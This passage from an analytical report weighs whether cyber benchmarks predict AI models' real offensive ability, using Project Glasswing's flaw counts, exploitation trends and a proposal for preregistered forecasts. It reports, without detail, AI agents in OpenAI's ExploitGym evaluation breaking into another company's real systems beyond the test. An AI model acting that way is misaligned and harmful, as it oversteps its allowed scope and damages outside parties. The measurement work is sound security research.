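In a second test, Astra found several new flaws in a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, it had used one of them to get from an ordinary account on the machine to full control of it. Because Astra started with an account, the test doesn't show that it could have broken in from outside.

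Several differences could explain why Astra succeeded here but failed on Irregular's Elite challenges. Irregular's runs had no access to the public internet, while OpenAI's had web access, many parallel assistants and a great deal of time. The goals also differ, since some FrontierCyber challenges start with only an incoming text message and require taking control of a phone and keeping it after a restart. A heavily protected browser can still be an easier target than that. "Hardened" very probably covers a wide range of difficulty, which would make the two results compatible.

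### Exploiting flaws and finding them

A real attack on an unknown flaw requires skill at both finding the flaw and exploiting it (turning it into a working attack). Most cyber benchmarks test exploitation, while most news about AI and real software is about finding flaws.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks into one index for exploitation. The April version of Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the 90% range is wide, at three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. This is strong evidence of a jump on benchmarks, but it can't confirm that benchmarks predict field results, because the index is itself made of benchmarks, including AISI's tiers.

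Epoch measured discovery by counting the serious flaws published by 21 large organisations. The counts were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The increase came just after Mythos Preview's release, but spending also rose sharply then, including up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch therefore considers it unclear how much Mythos Preview improved discovery, though it thinks the model raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter.

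The code library curl was a hard test because people had already examined it closely and had reportedly run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the earlier tools. It may be only slightly better at finding flaws, or curl may have had few left to find.

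Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, describes a comparison with a fixed budget. The security firm XBOW chose older versions of open-source web applications with flaws that people had since found, and gave each model 80 actions to find and exploit them. Without the source code, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, so if Opus had missed 30 flaws, Mythos Preview would have missed about 17. When both models also had the source code, Mythos Preview missed 55% fewer.

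The advantage mostly disappeared when XBOW compared models by cost. Mythos Preview was very expensive, and XBOW could get more accuracy for less money by giving a cheaper model more time. The size of Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws therefore depends on whether actions or spending is limited.

XBOW also found that taking away access to the running website hurt performance more than taking away the source code, even though every flaw in the test was visible in the code. Reading code should be even less sufficient on real websites, where many flaws come from settings or from the way safe components fit together. XBOW sells automated testing of live websites, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion is plausible. It suggests that success at reading source code may transfer only partly to attacks on running systems, where an attacker often can't see the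 code.

### Project Glasswing's record

The largest public record of flaws that AI has found in real software comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes the totals. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November:

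| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

The outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but they reviewed only about 17% of the total. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious, so the rate may differ for the rest. Anthropic also counts a flaw as real if someone had already reported it or if the maintainers don't plan to fix it.

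The main critic is VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) contrasts the 37,966 findings with only 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference between 217 and 629 fixes to two ways of counting. The lower figure counts entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the higher one includes every finding for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. The higher figure better measures whether the flaws were real.

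Both numbers make sense only as shares of the findings reported to maintainers, not of 37,966, because maintainers can't respond to findings they haven't received. They have patched about 12% of the findings reported to them. In May, they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6%, according to figures that Openwall (2026) quotes from Anthropic. The share doubled while the number of reports more than tripled, so slow patching explains at least part of the low total.

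VulnCheck also points to 1,654 duplicates in the ledger and suggests that other people found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. That has probably happened in some cases, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that many reported findings duplicated others of its own. Those duplicates inflated the count of discoveries but don't show that anyone else found the flaws first.

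The criticism of quality is stronger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Stenberg received 45 reports about curl from Anthropic and had analysed 34. According to VulnCheck, 19 of those 34 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor ones and nine were still waiting for a decision. That means six of the 25 decided cases (24%) were real vulnerabilities, compared with 94.2% in the outside firms' reviews. Curl is an unusually well-tested project, and Anthropic now sends some maintainers findings that no outside firm has checked, both of which would lower the rate.

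Claude also tends to rate flaws as more serious than they are. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* describes a review of 1,752 findings that Anthropic had listed as high or critical. The reviewers judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical.

Despite these problems, 629 patches are very strong evidence that models can find real flaws in software that nobody prepared for them. They don't show how closely this ability follows benchmark scores, because the totals combine Mythos Preview with other Claude models. Mozilla's results allow a rough comparison between models. The Indian Express reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The increase is consistent with a large improvement in the model, but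 Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

### What attackers have done

If these skills were easy to use in practice, we might expect attackers to exploit more flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited grew by 495 in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of published flaws grew by 45% over the same period.

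About 200 flaws published in that half-year came under attack within 31 days, almost the same number as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. Garrity concludes that the effect of AI on attacks was real but modest, and warns that evidence of an attack often appears long after a flaw becomes public.

The ratio of exploited flaws to newly published ones fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.9% in early 2025 and 1.4% in early 2026, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). It is often described as steady, but this is true only within 2026. In November, Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) again gave it as about 1.4%.

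A steady share is not very reassuring when the number of published flaws is rising so fast. Clubic reports that VulnCheck had added 1,363 exploited flaws to its catalogue during the year. Of these, 495 were added in the first half and 868 in the less than five months that followed, so the monthly rate rose from about 83 to more than 170. The increase is large, though some of the new entries may be older flaws for which VulnCheck only recently obtained evidence of exploitation.

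None of these figures measures how many attackers used AI. More published flaws give every attacker more to choose from, and attackers need only a few that work. Some of the strongest models have also been available only to selected organisations or with safeguards, so a low number of attacks could reflect limited access to these models rather than the models' limited skill.

Flaws that AI found are also a poor guide to AI-driven attacks. Garrity reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws (1.3%), and VulnCheck's November count for Anthropic's discoveries was two of 442. VulnCheck treats the second figure as evidence against claims that these models are dangerous. But defenders found and reported many of these flaws so that maintainers could fix them, and if that worked, we'd see a low rate of attacks. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI won't normally report it or credit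 the model.

HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Google has confirmed the first case of attackers using a zero-day exploit developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation.

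The clearest link between a benchmark and a real intrusion comes from an accident in 2026, when AI agents running OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation broke into another company's real systems. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident. Astra wasn't involved. The break-in was field transfer in the strict sense because those systems weren't part of the test, but one incident isn't enough to estimate how often agents would succeed outside a benchmark.

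### Why discoveries rarely give a success rate

If a company announces that its model has found zero-days in 40 programs, we know the model can find them, but we need to know how many programs it examined to estimate its chance of success on another one. The model succeeded on 80% of the programs if it examined 50, but on only 1% if it examined 4,000.

Even the number of programs isn't quite enough, because a search can last an hour or a month, and Glasswing's totals don't include the cost of each search. The totals also don't show how many flaws the models missed, since nobody knows how many there are. The 94.2% figure is the share of reported flaws that are real, not the share of existing flaws that the models find. A cautious model that reports only the few flaws it is sure of could score 100% on the first measure and almost zero on the second.

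Human help is another problem, because a researcher may choose a promising target, point the model at the right file, or steer it away from a dead end. ZeroPath, a security company, notes that people usually credit the model for such discoveries, although it's hard to separate its skill from the researcher's effort and the scaffold. OpenAI's browser test is unusually informative because the experts weren't allowed to help in this way. But people still chose the target and noticed the missing protections, and OpenAI mentions several such tests but describes only two.

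Public results are also a biased sample. Companies have reasons to announce impressive discoveries and to say little about failed searches. Other successes stay secret because a maintainer may need time to prepare a patch or an attacker wants to keep using the flaw. Partners in Glasswing can also fix flaws in their own products without those flaws appearing in Anthropic's ledger, as KIberblick points out. The public record could therefore make models look better or worse than they are.

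Finally, not every flaw allows a successful attack. Irregular notes that the faulty code may not run in the software's usual setup, or an attacker may have no way to reach it. FrontierCyber avoids this problem by requiring a specific result. It also counts failures, so it can report a success rate.

### Testing whether scores predict field results

FrontierCyber's results allow a rough test, after the fact, of whether Astra's score could have been forecast from Sol's score and another benchmark. A simple method is to assume that the odds of success rise by the same factor from Sol to Astra on both benchmarks. On CyScenarioBench, Astra's odds were 3.9 times Sol's. Sol's odds on FrontierCyber were 34 to 192, or about 0.18, so the forecast for Astra is odds of about 0.69, or a success rate of 41%.

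| Benchmark used for the forecast | Forecast for Astra on FrontierCyber |
|---|---|
| Atomic Challenges, evasion only | 16% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 21% |
| ExploitGym | 23% |
| CyScenarioBench | 41% |
| ExploitBench, newer flaws | 47% or 66%, depending on Sol's limits |
| SRE-Bench | 51% |
| **Actual result** | **38%** |

All the benchmarks correctly predict an improvement, but their forecasts range from almost none to more than a fourfold increase. CyScenarioBench's forecast was closest to the actual result, perhaps because the benchmark also rewards planning and recovery from mistakes. It could also be luck, or a result of Irregular having built both tests.

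The same method does badly on Sandbox Bench. Starting from Sol's one success in 22, the forecast for Astra from CyScenarioBench would have been 16%, and the highest forecast would have been 34%, but Astra actually scored 45%. Sol's single success is a very uncertain starting point, so this isn't strong evidence against the method, but it is a reason not to trust CyScenarioBench just because it worked once.

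There are so many benchmarks that someone who already knows how a model did on real targets can nearly always find one that would have predicted it. In a proper test, therefore, forecasters would publish their method and numerical forecasts before the model attempts any real targets. They would also fix the list of targets, the budget and the amount of human help in advance, and count every attempt. ZeroPath's design has some of these features. It uses the latest versions of important internet software, which have no known flaws, along with versions from 2010 and 2015. The older versions should provide enough successes to compare models even if the current ones prove too hard.

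The forecasts would also need to beat a simple alternative, because newer models tend to do better at everything. Here are invented results for three models:

| Model | Forecast from release date | Forecast from CTF score | Result on 200 real targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| G | 30% | 41% | 27% |
| H | 40% | 44% | 47% |

In this example, the CTF scores rise along with the field results but add no predictive value beyond the release date. Forecasts based on the scores miss by 6.3 points on average, while forecasts based only on the release date miss by 5.3. Three models would be too few to settle the matter. A real test would need a dozen or more, preferably including several released at about the same time.

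Irregular has already done part of this by predicting the difficulty of each challenge before the runs and comparing the predictions with the results. But it predicted how hard the targets would be, not how well a particular model would do given its benchmark scores. AISI's mistaken forecast about Zero Energy was about models, but a single forecast about a simulated network can't show how well benchmark scores predict results on real systems.

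Forecasters may not want to publish their predictions in full if these reveal which products they plan to test. They could instead publish a short code calculated from the predictions, then reveal the predictions once the maintainers have fixed whatever the models found. Anyone could then check that the predictions match the code. Anthropic already does this in its ledger for flaws it has not yet revealed.
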